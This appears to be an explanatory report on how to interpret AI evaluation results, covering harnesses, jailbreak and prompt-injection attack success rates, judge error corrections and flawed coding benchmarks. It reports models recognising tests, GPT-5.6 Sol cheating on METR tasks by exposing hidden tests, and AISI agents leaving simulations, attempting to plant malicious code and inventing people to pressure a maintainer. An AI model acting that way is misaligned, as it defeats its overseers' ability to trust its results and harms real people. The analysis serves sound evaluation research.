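A tester can also change an AI system's score without changing the model. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The model plays through a harness, which is software that passes it information about the game and carries out its moves. Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's Standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9 percent with another harness, which used OpenAI's features for managing what the model keeps in view during the game.

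The foundation uses the 62.7 percent figure to compare Astra with other models, because they can all use the Standard harness. The 99.9 percent figure is more useful for judging what Astra can do with good supporting software, which is often the more urgent question in a safety test. If a model fails to carry out a dangerous task in a poor harness, the harness may be the reason. DOT&E similarly specifies the full set of sensors when it assesses the homeland defence, because an interceptor could do much worse without them.

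### Models that recognise a test

A missile target behaves the same way in a test as in real use, but an AI model may be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. The score was how often a model gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen test than to a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing would give 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

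Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably at least as good at it. The result doesn't establish that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, and the researchers prompted the models to consider the question, which a model in ordinary use might never do. But the possible distortion is large. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of cases when it thinks it is in a test and in 10 percent when it thinks the situation is real. Suppose also that it recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real cases for tests. The rates are then

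in testing: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 10 = 2.8 percent

in use: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 10 = 9.1 percent

More runs of the same test would only measure the 2.8 percent more precisely. Testers can reduce the gap by building tests from real conversations or by checking how the model behaves after release.

### Wording that fits the test

To publish a rate for real use, a developer needs either a fair sample of real cases with known outcomes or a simulation that independent experts have validated for the relevant conditions. Without either, the developer should give the test conditions in the same sentence as the number, so that the number is hard to quote without them.

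| Kind of test | Wording it supports | Wording it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted interception tests | "Hit the target in 12 of 20 tests, by the agency's scoring, with at most simple countermeasures" | "Has a 60 percent chance of stopping an enemy missile" |
| One salvo test | "Has fired two interceptors at one target and hit both intended objects" | "Can defeat a missile by firing several interceptors" |
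| Fixed set of attack prompts | "Let through 4.4 percent of 10,000 machine-written attacks" | "Blocks 95 percent of attackers" |
| Trial with paid attackers | "183 people found no universal jailbreak of this version in about 3,000 hours" | "Cannot be jailbroken" |
| Capability test with a named harness | "Scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness" | "Can do no better than 62.7 percent" |
| Behaviour test that the model may recognise | "Broke the rule in 2.8 percent of test runs" | "Will break the rule in 2.8 percent of cases" |

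## Attack success rates in AI red-team tests

Even when a developer claims no more for an attack success rate than its test supports, comparing that rate with another can mislead. People often make such comparisons to argue that one model is safer than another or that a new attack is more effective than an old one. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these conclusions are unsound, because the two rates measure different things or because scoring errors could explain the difference.

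### What the rate estimates

An attack success rate estimates the chance that an attacker achieves a goal. That chance has no definite value until someone specifies a threat model, which Chouldechova and colleagues divide into three parts. The success criterion defines which replies or actions count as harmful. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The conditions cover everything else, including the attacker's methods, knowledge and number of tries.

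A test only approximates the threat model. It uses a judge in place of the success criterion and a few hundred requests in place of everything attackers might ask for. The measured rate is useful to the extent that these are good substitutes.

An attack success rate can depend heavily on how the attacks were chosen. In July 2026 the AI safety organisation FAR.AI tested how well leading models resist jailbreaks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and another 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together. A combination counted as universal if it worked on more than 75 percent of the test requests in at least one of five fields, such as biological weapons or hacking. Against Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations (6 percent) were universal, compared with 385 of the expert's (77 percent). The model, the requests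 and the judge were the same for both sets, but the two rates describe attackers with different knowledge of which techniques tend to work.

Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for comparing rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing a new drug's two-year survival rate with an old drug's three-year rate fails this requirement, however many patients took part. Measurement validity means that each test measures its estimand. A precisely defined estimand can still be irrelevant. If a tester defined a harmful reply as one that contains the word "hibiscus", they could measure the rate perfectly, but it would have nothing to do with safety. Narrow confidence intervals do not fix any of these problems.

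Developers' safety documents often fail the coherence requirement. The technology news site VentureBeat compared how four companies report tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Anthropic gave rates for Claude Opus 4.8 in several settings and after different numbers of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5 on an internal test with known attacks. Meta used a public set of 97 tasks. Google published no rate for its Gemini 3 models, and the other three companies' headline figures come from tests too different to support a meaningful ranking.

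### One try or the best of many

Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of incoherence is a comparison published in 2023 by Huang and colleagues. Huang's team attacked the model Llama 2 13B Chat and reported a success rate of 0.89 for its own method, against 0.31 for an established one. The team took one reply to each request when testing the established method, but collected 392 replies to each request when testing its own, using 49 different settings for how the model picks its words. A scoring program then chose the most promising of the 392 replies for the judge.

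The 0.89 is therefore the rate at which at least one of 392 tries succeeded, while the 0.31 is the success rate for a single try. An attack with a 1 percent chance of success per try has a 98 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries, so the new method could have reached 0.89 even if each of its tries was much less likely to succeed than the old method's single try.

To isolate the effect of the settings, Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 replies under each setting. The single-try rate stayed near 20 percent, except under the settings that made the model's word choice most random. The best-of-49 rate rose as the settings became more random. More random settings reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which can be enough for an attacker to succeed at least once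 in 49 tries.

Chouldechova and colleagues checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the plain request. Chu and colleagues (2024) had tested 17 methods with about 50 tries per goal each, but had sent the plain request only once as a baseline. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat, with a setting that makes replies unusually varied, the success rate was 0.83. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on that model, and most of the others were below 0.6. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 0.83 and 0.88 means little. The model is also small and dates from 2023, and a current one might refuse the plain request every time. But a researcher who claims a new attack works should at least show that it beats repeating the plain request the same number of times.

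A published single-try success rate is not enough to calculate the rate for many tries, because it is an average over goals that may have different chances of success. For one goal with a chance *p* per try, the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> gives the chance of success within *N* tries. Suppose the single-try rate across a test is 20 percent. If every goal has a 20 percent chance per try, attackers will achieve practically all of them within 50 tries. If attacks always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, the rate will stay at 20 percent regardless of the number of tries.

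*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) models the chance that a try succeeds as varying between goals according to a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1. For large *N*, the share of goals still unmet then shrinks in proportion to *N*<sup>−α</sup>, where α is small if many goals have a chance close to zero. Making a hundred times as many tries cuts the unmet share to a tenth if α is 0.5, but only to about a third if α is 0.25.

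Published prompt-injection results show how much attack success rates differ between goals. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports on five malicious tasks that testers tried to make an agent carry out. The agent ran on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The rates for newer Claude models in the table below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, from VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, and from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), which quotes Anthropic. The last column applies the formula as if every goal had the same chance of success.

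| Test | One try | Many tries | If all goals had the same chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five tasks | 57 percent | 80 percent in 25 | almost 100 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 percent | 33.6 percent in 10 | 38 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7 percent | 63 percent in 100 | 99 percent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8 percent | 78.6 percent in 200 | almost 100 percent |
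| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5 percent | 5.5 percent in 15 | 7 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 percent | 2.0 percent in 15 | 3 percent |

The real rate for many tries is lower than the formula predicts in every row, and the difference is large after 100 or more tries. Testers therefore have to measure the rate at several numbers of tries. The relevant rate depends on how many tries the attacker can make. The many-try rate applies to someone who can send a chatbot the same request all day, while a rate closer to the single-try rate applies to a thief whose victim would be alerted by one suspicious email.

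The rows cannot be used to rank the models because the tests differed. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, and in the graphical interface its safeguards lowered the attack success rate within 200 tries from 78.6 to 57.1 percent. Anthropic's own comparison for Opus 5 is more coherent because it gives rates for several models on one benchmark, all within 15 tries. The rate was 2.0 percent for Opus 5, 16.5 percent for Muse Spark (the best model from another company), and 20.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This ranking still depends on the attacks suiting each model about equally well. CAISI's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while an attack red-teamers developed for that model succeeded 81 percent of the time.

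### What a judge's errors do to the rate

Even when two attack success rates estimate comparable quantities, their validity depends heavily on the judge, which in most large tests is an AI model. Let *a* be the true attack success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes.

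Out of all the attacks, a share *a* are real successes, and the judge counts TPR × *a* of them. The other 1 − *a* are failures, and the judge wrongly counts FPR × (1 − *a*). The rate that testers should expect to measure is the sum:

expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally safe systems can get different scores. Both systems have a true rate of 0.5, and the judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. On the first system's replies, the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, which gives an expected rate of 0.45 + 0.15, or 0.60. On the second system's replies, it has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, which gives 0.38 + 0.08, or 0.46. The first system looks considerably less safe only because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. The scores can differ in this way even when a developer truthfully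 states that the judge is "80 percent accurate on both models".

Judges score some models less accurately than others. Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) noticed that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's harmless ways of responding for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. They also scored one attack with two judges. The attack succeeded on 24 percent of goals against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge, but on 64 and 36 percent according to a ChatGPT judge, so the choice of judge changed which model appeared safer.

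False positives do the most damage when real successes are rare, as everyone hopes they will be. With a true rate of 1 percent, a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05, the expected rate is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0585

or about 5.9 percent. Of this, 4.95 points are false, so about 85 percent of the counted successes never happened. If the developer then improves the safeguard until the true rate is 0.1 percent, the measured rate falls only to 5.1 percent. The developer has made the system ten times safer, and the test barely registers it.

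Best-of-many scoring makes this worse, because the judge gets as many chances to make a mistake as the attacker gets tries. Suppose a model refuses every request, and a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of its replies, independently of each other. After 392 tries per goal, the judge will have recorded at least one success for 98 percent of the goals. The arithmetic is the same as for a real 1 percent chance of success, so the final rate cannot distinguish a weak model from a slightly careless judge. (Real mistakes are not independent, since a judge that handles one refusal correctly will probably handle a near-identical one correctly too, so the effect is usually smaller.)

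### Correcting for the judge

As with the searchers who missed craters, anybody who knows the judge's error rates can work backwards to the true rate:

*a* = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this estimator to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. For the two equally safe systems in the example, it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5 and (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5.

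The correction fails if the judge is no better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) assumes that TPR is greater than FPR. If they are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. If they are close, the formula magnifies errors. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence intervals can then widen sharply.

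Testers also don't know the error rates in advance. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that they have to estimate them from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled, and that the final interval should include the uncertainty from that step. When successes are rare, the sample has to be large. In the earlier example, a measured rate of 5.85 percent and an FPR of 5 percent gave a corrected rate of 1 percent. If the calibration set had put the FPR at 4 percent, the corrected rate would have been about 2.2 percent, and with an FPR of 6 percent it would have been slightly below zero, which is impossible. Estimating an FPR of 5 percent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 replies that people have labelled as failures.

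Correcting one model's success rate with judge error rates measured on another model's replies assumes that the judge errs equally on both. If it doesn't, the correction can make a comparison less accurate than leaving the rates uncorrected. Suppose the testers of the two equally safe systems pool their labels and use the average TPR of 0.83 and FPR of 0.23 for both. The corrected rates are then 0.62 and 0.38, which widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to about 23.

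*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers a method, called PPI++, that avoids estimating TPR and FPR. It starts with the success rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it:

estimate = human rate in sample + λ × (judge's rate in test − judge's rate in sample)

Analysts choose the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible, so a poor judge gets a small weight. But the method requires a labelled sample that is representative of the test in question, so analysts need new labels for each model.

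For a best-of-many success rate, testers need the judge's error rates for whole goals, because a judge with a very low false positive rate on single replies can have a very high one on sets of 392 replies.

### How accurate the judges are

Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six widely used judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled. One set contains 330 replies from GPT-4o mini, none of them outright refusals, and people labelled 73 of them as successes. The judge from JailbreakBench, a standard test suite, agreed with the human labels 85.5 percent of the time, but a judge that called every reply a failure would have agreed 78 percent of the time. When the JailbreakBench judge counted a reply as a success, the human label agreed only 64.7 percent of the time.

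Mu's figures imply that this judge found about 55 of the 73 successes, missed 18 and wrongly counted 30 failures as successes. It would therefore have reported 85 successes out of 330, or 26 percent, when the true rate was 22 percent. The two rates are close only because the missed successes and the wrongly counted failures largely cancel. With the same error rates and a true rate of 1 percent, the judge would have reported about 12 percent.

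The best of the six, JADES, splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with people on 95.2 percent of the same replies, with an FPR of 3.9 percent. On the second set, 400 replies that included refusals, it had 92.3 percent agreement and an FPR of 5.8 percent. JADES's developers also created the second set, which may favour it, but this doesn't affect its lead on the first. Mu gave five of the judges the same underlying model, so their differences come mainly from their methods.

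Human labels are also imperfect. Three people labelled each of the 400 replies, and their agreement was 0.823, where 1 is perfect. Mu also counted partial successes as successes, and a stricter criterion would change every judge's error rates.

Timm and colleagues checked their judging system, which combines three automated scores, against 600 replies labelled by their red-teamers. The system agreed with 89.0 percent of the labels. It counted 2.3 percent of failures as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successes. Error rates varied by subject. The system missed 33 percent of successes in biology and 11.4 percent in hacking, and its false positive rate was 7.6 percent in chemistry and below 3 percent in every other subject.

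Because the judge misses so many successes, it is hard for an attack to qualify as universal. At the average error rates, an attack that worked on 90 percent of requests would score about 69 percent, below the required 75. It would have to work on about 98 percent to qualify. The reported numbers of universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge could have scored some attacks on these models just below the threshold when they should have qualified, but because it catches three-quarters of successes, it is unlikely to have missed an attack that worked almost every time.

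These calculations are only rough because the team chose 400 of the 600 replies to balance the judge's verdicts of success and failure. In the full test, the judge may have given far more verdicts of failure, and so wrongly marked proportionally more successes as failures. Unless the analysts weight the cases to allow for this, the calculations would then understate the miss rate, at 23.6 percent, and overstate the false positive rate, at 2.3 percent.

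*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on attacks against four open models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For replies from Llama-3.1-8B, the probability that the judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Averaging several judges did not solve the problem, and on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer.

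Mu's judges did far better, probably in large part because the two studies selected replies differently. The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* used only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the plain refusals that any judge can recognise. Its near-chance result therefore applies to disputed cases, not to a whole test. The audit's figures are also inconsistent, with counts of 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless replies but percentages of 78 harmful and 22 harmless. If the counts are right, only about a fifth of the flagged replies were harmful.

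The disputed cases matter most in best-of-many scoring, where one flagged reply is enough to count as a success. One attack in the audit tries each request up to 10,000 times, making small random changes to the text each time. In one comparison, it had the highest measured success rate but the lowest after the rates were multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that people confirmed. This correction removes false successes but cannot restore missed ones, because nobody labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as safe. The audit recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

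### Requests that break no rule

An attack success rate is invalid if the test requests are not harmful, even if compliance is judged perfectly. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests, ten for each of 16 kinds of behaviour that AI companies' policies forbid. Even without a jailbreak, models complied with 31 to 52 percent of the requests, and with 80 percent or more in some categories. These rates mean that either the models were very unsafe or the requests were flawed.

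Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that one in the "adult content" category was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", which a model can answer without violating any sensible reading of the policies. Chu's team had reported that jailbreaks succeeded over 80 percent of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the political activities category, despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one would clearly have broken the policy, while seven were borderline and two were clearly harmless. Several requests began with "Can you", so a model could comply by saying it was able to help and asking for details.

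This kind of error sets a minimum attack success rate. If 30 percent of the requests are harmless and a model sensibly answers all of them, its measured rate will be at least 30 percent even if it refuses every dangerous request. A model that also refuses the harmless requests will look safer. The minimum can vary between categories of harm, which undermines claims that a model is weaker on one than another. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to giving a beginner's test in one subject and a graduate test in another.

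Timm and colleagues vetted half of their 360 requests more carefully. Two outside specialists rated each of these 180 on whether it was technically sensible, whether it went beyond ordinary dual-use knowledge, and whether an innocent rephrasing could get the same information. The team avoided requests that were harmful only because of a stated intention, since an attacker can leave the intention out. The specialists partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives, where dangerous and industrial knowledge overlap. As a further check, the team sent the requests without a jailbreak, and the models refused nearly all of those about chemistry and explosives. Chu's team had also sent its requests without a jailbreak, and the high compliance it found was a reason to re-examine the list.

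### When one failure is enough

Many red-teamers want to find out whether a system can fail in a certain way, not how often it does, and one confirmed case is enough to show that it can. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exclude such work from their criticism. Extracting one set of forbidden instructions disproves the claim that a safeguard always holds, even if it took 10,000 tries and an unusual request. It also gives the developer a specific failure to study and fix.

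However, someone competent has to confirm the case by reading the reply and checking that the request was really forbidden. With the judge from the earlier example and a true success rate of 1 percent, a flagged success has only about a 15 percent chance of being real.

Showing that at least one attack works also doesn't help anyone choose between systems once every system has failed. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* discusses a contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models, but the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference should matter to a company choosing a model for its email assistant, provided the participants tried about equally hard against each model.

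The harm from one successful attack can matter more than a low success rate. CAISI's five tasks ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom, and the 57 percent average weighted them equally. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argues that developers should still take the risk seriously.

A test that finds a failure is much stronger evidence than one that finds none. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails their minimum standard lacks state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure, because their test leaves out many attacks, including those that adapt to the model's replies. They also estimate that finding one universal jailbreak by random search would cost an attacker an average of about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. For the models on which they found none, they could calculate only a minimum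 cost, which applies only to attackers who use the same search method.

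## Confirming the outcomes of AI capability and safety tests

A judge's error rates measure how often it is wrong over many replies, but not whether a particular pass or failure is right. Checking a single result means going back to the case and looking for better evidence than the original score.

### Ways to check one result

When an AI agent is tested on repairing a faulty program, the result usually comes from an automatic grader, which runs the repaired program and compares its output with the expected output. Graders are cheap to run and consistent, but they check only what their designers thought of. A grader may fail a correct repair because it differs from the designer's own in some irrelevant way, or pass a program that just prints the expected answers.

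A tester can read the transcript, the log of what the agent wrote and did, which may reveal that the agent copied the answer from a hidden file. Transcripts can be very long, so testers often have another model search them first, and the search can miss things. A transcript is also poor evidence of how the agent interpreted its situation, since a model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

Somebody else can try to reproduce the result by installing the repair on a clean machine. Success confirms that the repair works, but not that the agent found it honestly. Failure is harder to interpret because the second machine may have different software.

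An expert reviewer can catch a repair that passes every test but opens a security hole. But experts disagree with each other, and they may know which answer their employer hopes for.

The last check is whether the program's maintainers adopt the repair and users stop reporting the fault. This real-world evidence is usually the most convincing, but it arrives late and depends on other people, since overworked maintainers can leave a good repair unused for months.

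### Coding tests that reject correct answers

Faulty graders can distort even widely quoted scores. Each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives a model a description of a problem and the code from before the real fix. Hidden tests, mostly written for that fix, then determine whether the model's version passes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

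In 49 tasks the tests were too narrow, requiring details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to make a drawing tool read type hints (notes in the code about what kind of data it expects). The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 26 tasks the tests were too broad. In one of these, the original repair fixed three faults and the tests checked all three, but only one was in the description. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

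OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a good model often failed, which are more likely to have faulty tests, so the 59.4 percent flaw rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are 16 percent of the 500, and the 362 unaudited tasks may include more. A model that failed all 82 and solved every other task would score about 84 percent. The best published score had risen slowly, from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the benchmark could measure little further improvement.

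GPT-5.2 solved 31 flawed tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for. In its reasoning, the model mentioned that the parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of the software, which it had evidently learned in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Grading does not show whether a model remembered an answer or worked it out.

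OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks by running the tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4 percent of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1 percent. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

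The flaws in SWE-bench Pro could cause false passes as well as false failures. Some tests checked so little that an incomplete repair could pass, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4 percent of all tasks. The scores also suggest that models were passing broken tasks. Top models had reached 80.3 percent, so they failed only 19.7 percent of tasks. If 30 percent are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models passed tasks by copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

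A company has a reason to blame a test that its models fail, but OpenAI published examples from SWE-bench Verified that anyone can inspect, and an outside audit of SWE-bench Pro gives some support to its estimate. The audit, a post on the forum LessWrong titled *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, covers the whole benchmark and finds 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. OpenAI's two reviews give 23 and 25 percent when tasks whose main problem was weak tests are excluded.

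### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics allows a much stricter automatic grader. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs detailed enough for a computer to check that each step follows from the ones before. An author who leaves a gap marks it with the word "sorry". In August 2026 OpenAI released solutions to ten old problems, and Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean versions of all ten contained no "sorry".

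A complete Lean proof removes the need to trust the model's reasoning, but someone still needs to check that the theorem written in Lean is the one mathematicians care about. A mistake in a definition can turn a hard problem into an easy one. A Lean proof also doesn't show that a result is new or important.

OpenAI's October release was far larger and less thoroughly checked. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors.

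The warning proved justified the next day, when OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised another 14 to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs. Those 17 are about 2 percent of the release, but this is not an error rate, since hardly anyone had had time to read hundreds of papers. OpenAI itself had acknowledged in February, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* points out that experts often need months or years to accept a major result, and that the panel of mathematicians OpenAI had consulted had not endorsed the findings.

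When the ten August results came out, the software developer Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had paid to attempt without success. In its October release, OpenAI put the number of problems attempted at roughly 4,000. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives about 9 percent, but this is not a success rate because a family need not correspond to one problem, some results are only partial progress, and OpenAI published only the results it judged significant.

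The panel had also urged AI companies to disclose their prompts, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI published estimates of the computing power but not the prompts. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly every result came from one agent answering one prompt. Mathematicians can check the proofs, but without the prompts they can't repeat the experiment or judge how much the prompts helped.

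### One model with three time horizons

Coding tasks have no equivalent of a complete Lean proof, so testers have to read a model's transcripts to learn how it passed. In June 2026, one model's results depended almost entirely on how testers treated the cheating they found.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that each take people between a few minutes and a day.

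METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made intermediate submissions with concealed code that exposed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software.

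| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR faces the same choice as missile testers deciding whether to exclude a trial. It usually counts cheating as failure. This measures what the model accomplishes within the rules, but it may understate the model's ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Dropping the runs assumes that, without cheating, the model would have done as well on those tasks as on similar ones, which is doubtful if it cheats most when the honest route is hard. Dropping them also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval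 extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can pass by any means, which could matter to somebody worried about hacking but is a poor guide to whether the model can write software.

The 11.3-hour figure also depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any cheating it missed counts as legitimate success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

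METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond other leading models on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

Reviewers who read transcripts also have to choose a unit to count. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes tests in July in which the British institute ran seven models on simulated networks. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Some agents went beyond the simulation and targeted real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it.

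AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs. Its figures give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Unsanctioned actions occurred in 8 percent of runs overall and 21 percent of Mythos 5 runs. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16 percent, but this is not a share of runs, because one run can contain several actions. The number of actions also depends on how finely the reviewers divide an agent's behaviour. For example, using three fake accounts to press the same maintainer could count as one action or three. AISI cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity.

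Runs are a better unit, but these runs weren't independent either. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An ordinary confidence interval for 9 runs out of 43 would be about 10 to 36 percent, which would be too narrow if one agent's behaviour led to another's.

The evidence for the worst actions is strong. AISI's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from, and then found the agent's malicious proposal on the public site GitHub. A human maintainer had refused the code, and GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms. Reviewers then searched all 122 runs using automatic scanning and expert reading, which could have missed subtler cases. AISI says it has found no resulting harm, but it inferred this from an absence of reports.

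It is still unclear from the transcripts whether the agents understood that the people were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its limits. The 21 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of how often Mythos 5 would do this in ordinary use.

### From suspected vulnerabilities to repairs

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities", meaning software faults that an attacker could exploit. Outsiders could not check this at the time. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that 99 percent of the faults remained unrepaired and that Anthropic had not reported how many it had validated. Some outsiders took the claim seriously anyway. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting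 Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supported the decision to limit access to the model.

Anthropic has since published counts for each stage of checking in *Project Glasswing* (May 2026), which covers over 1,000 open-source projects. The model had rated 6,202 of its findings as high or critical in severity. Reviewers, nearly all from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and judged 1,587 (90.6 percent) to be real faults, but they rated only 1,094 (62.4 percent of those examined) as high or critical. The model was therefore much better at finding faults than at rating them, and 62.4 percent is the relevant figure for a claim about severe vulnerabilities.

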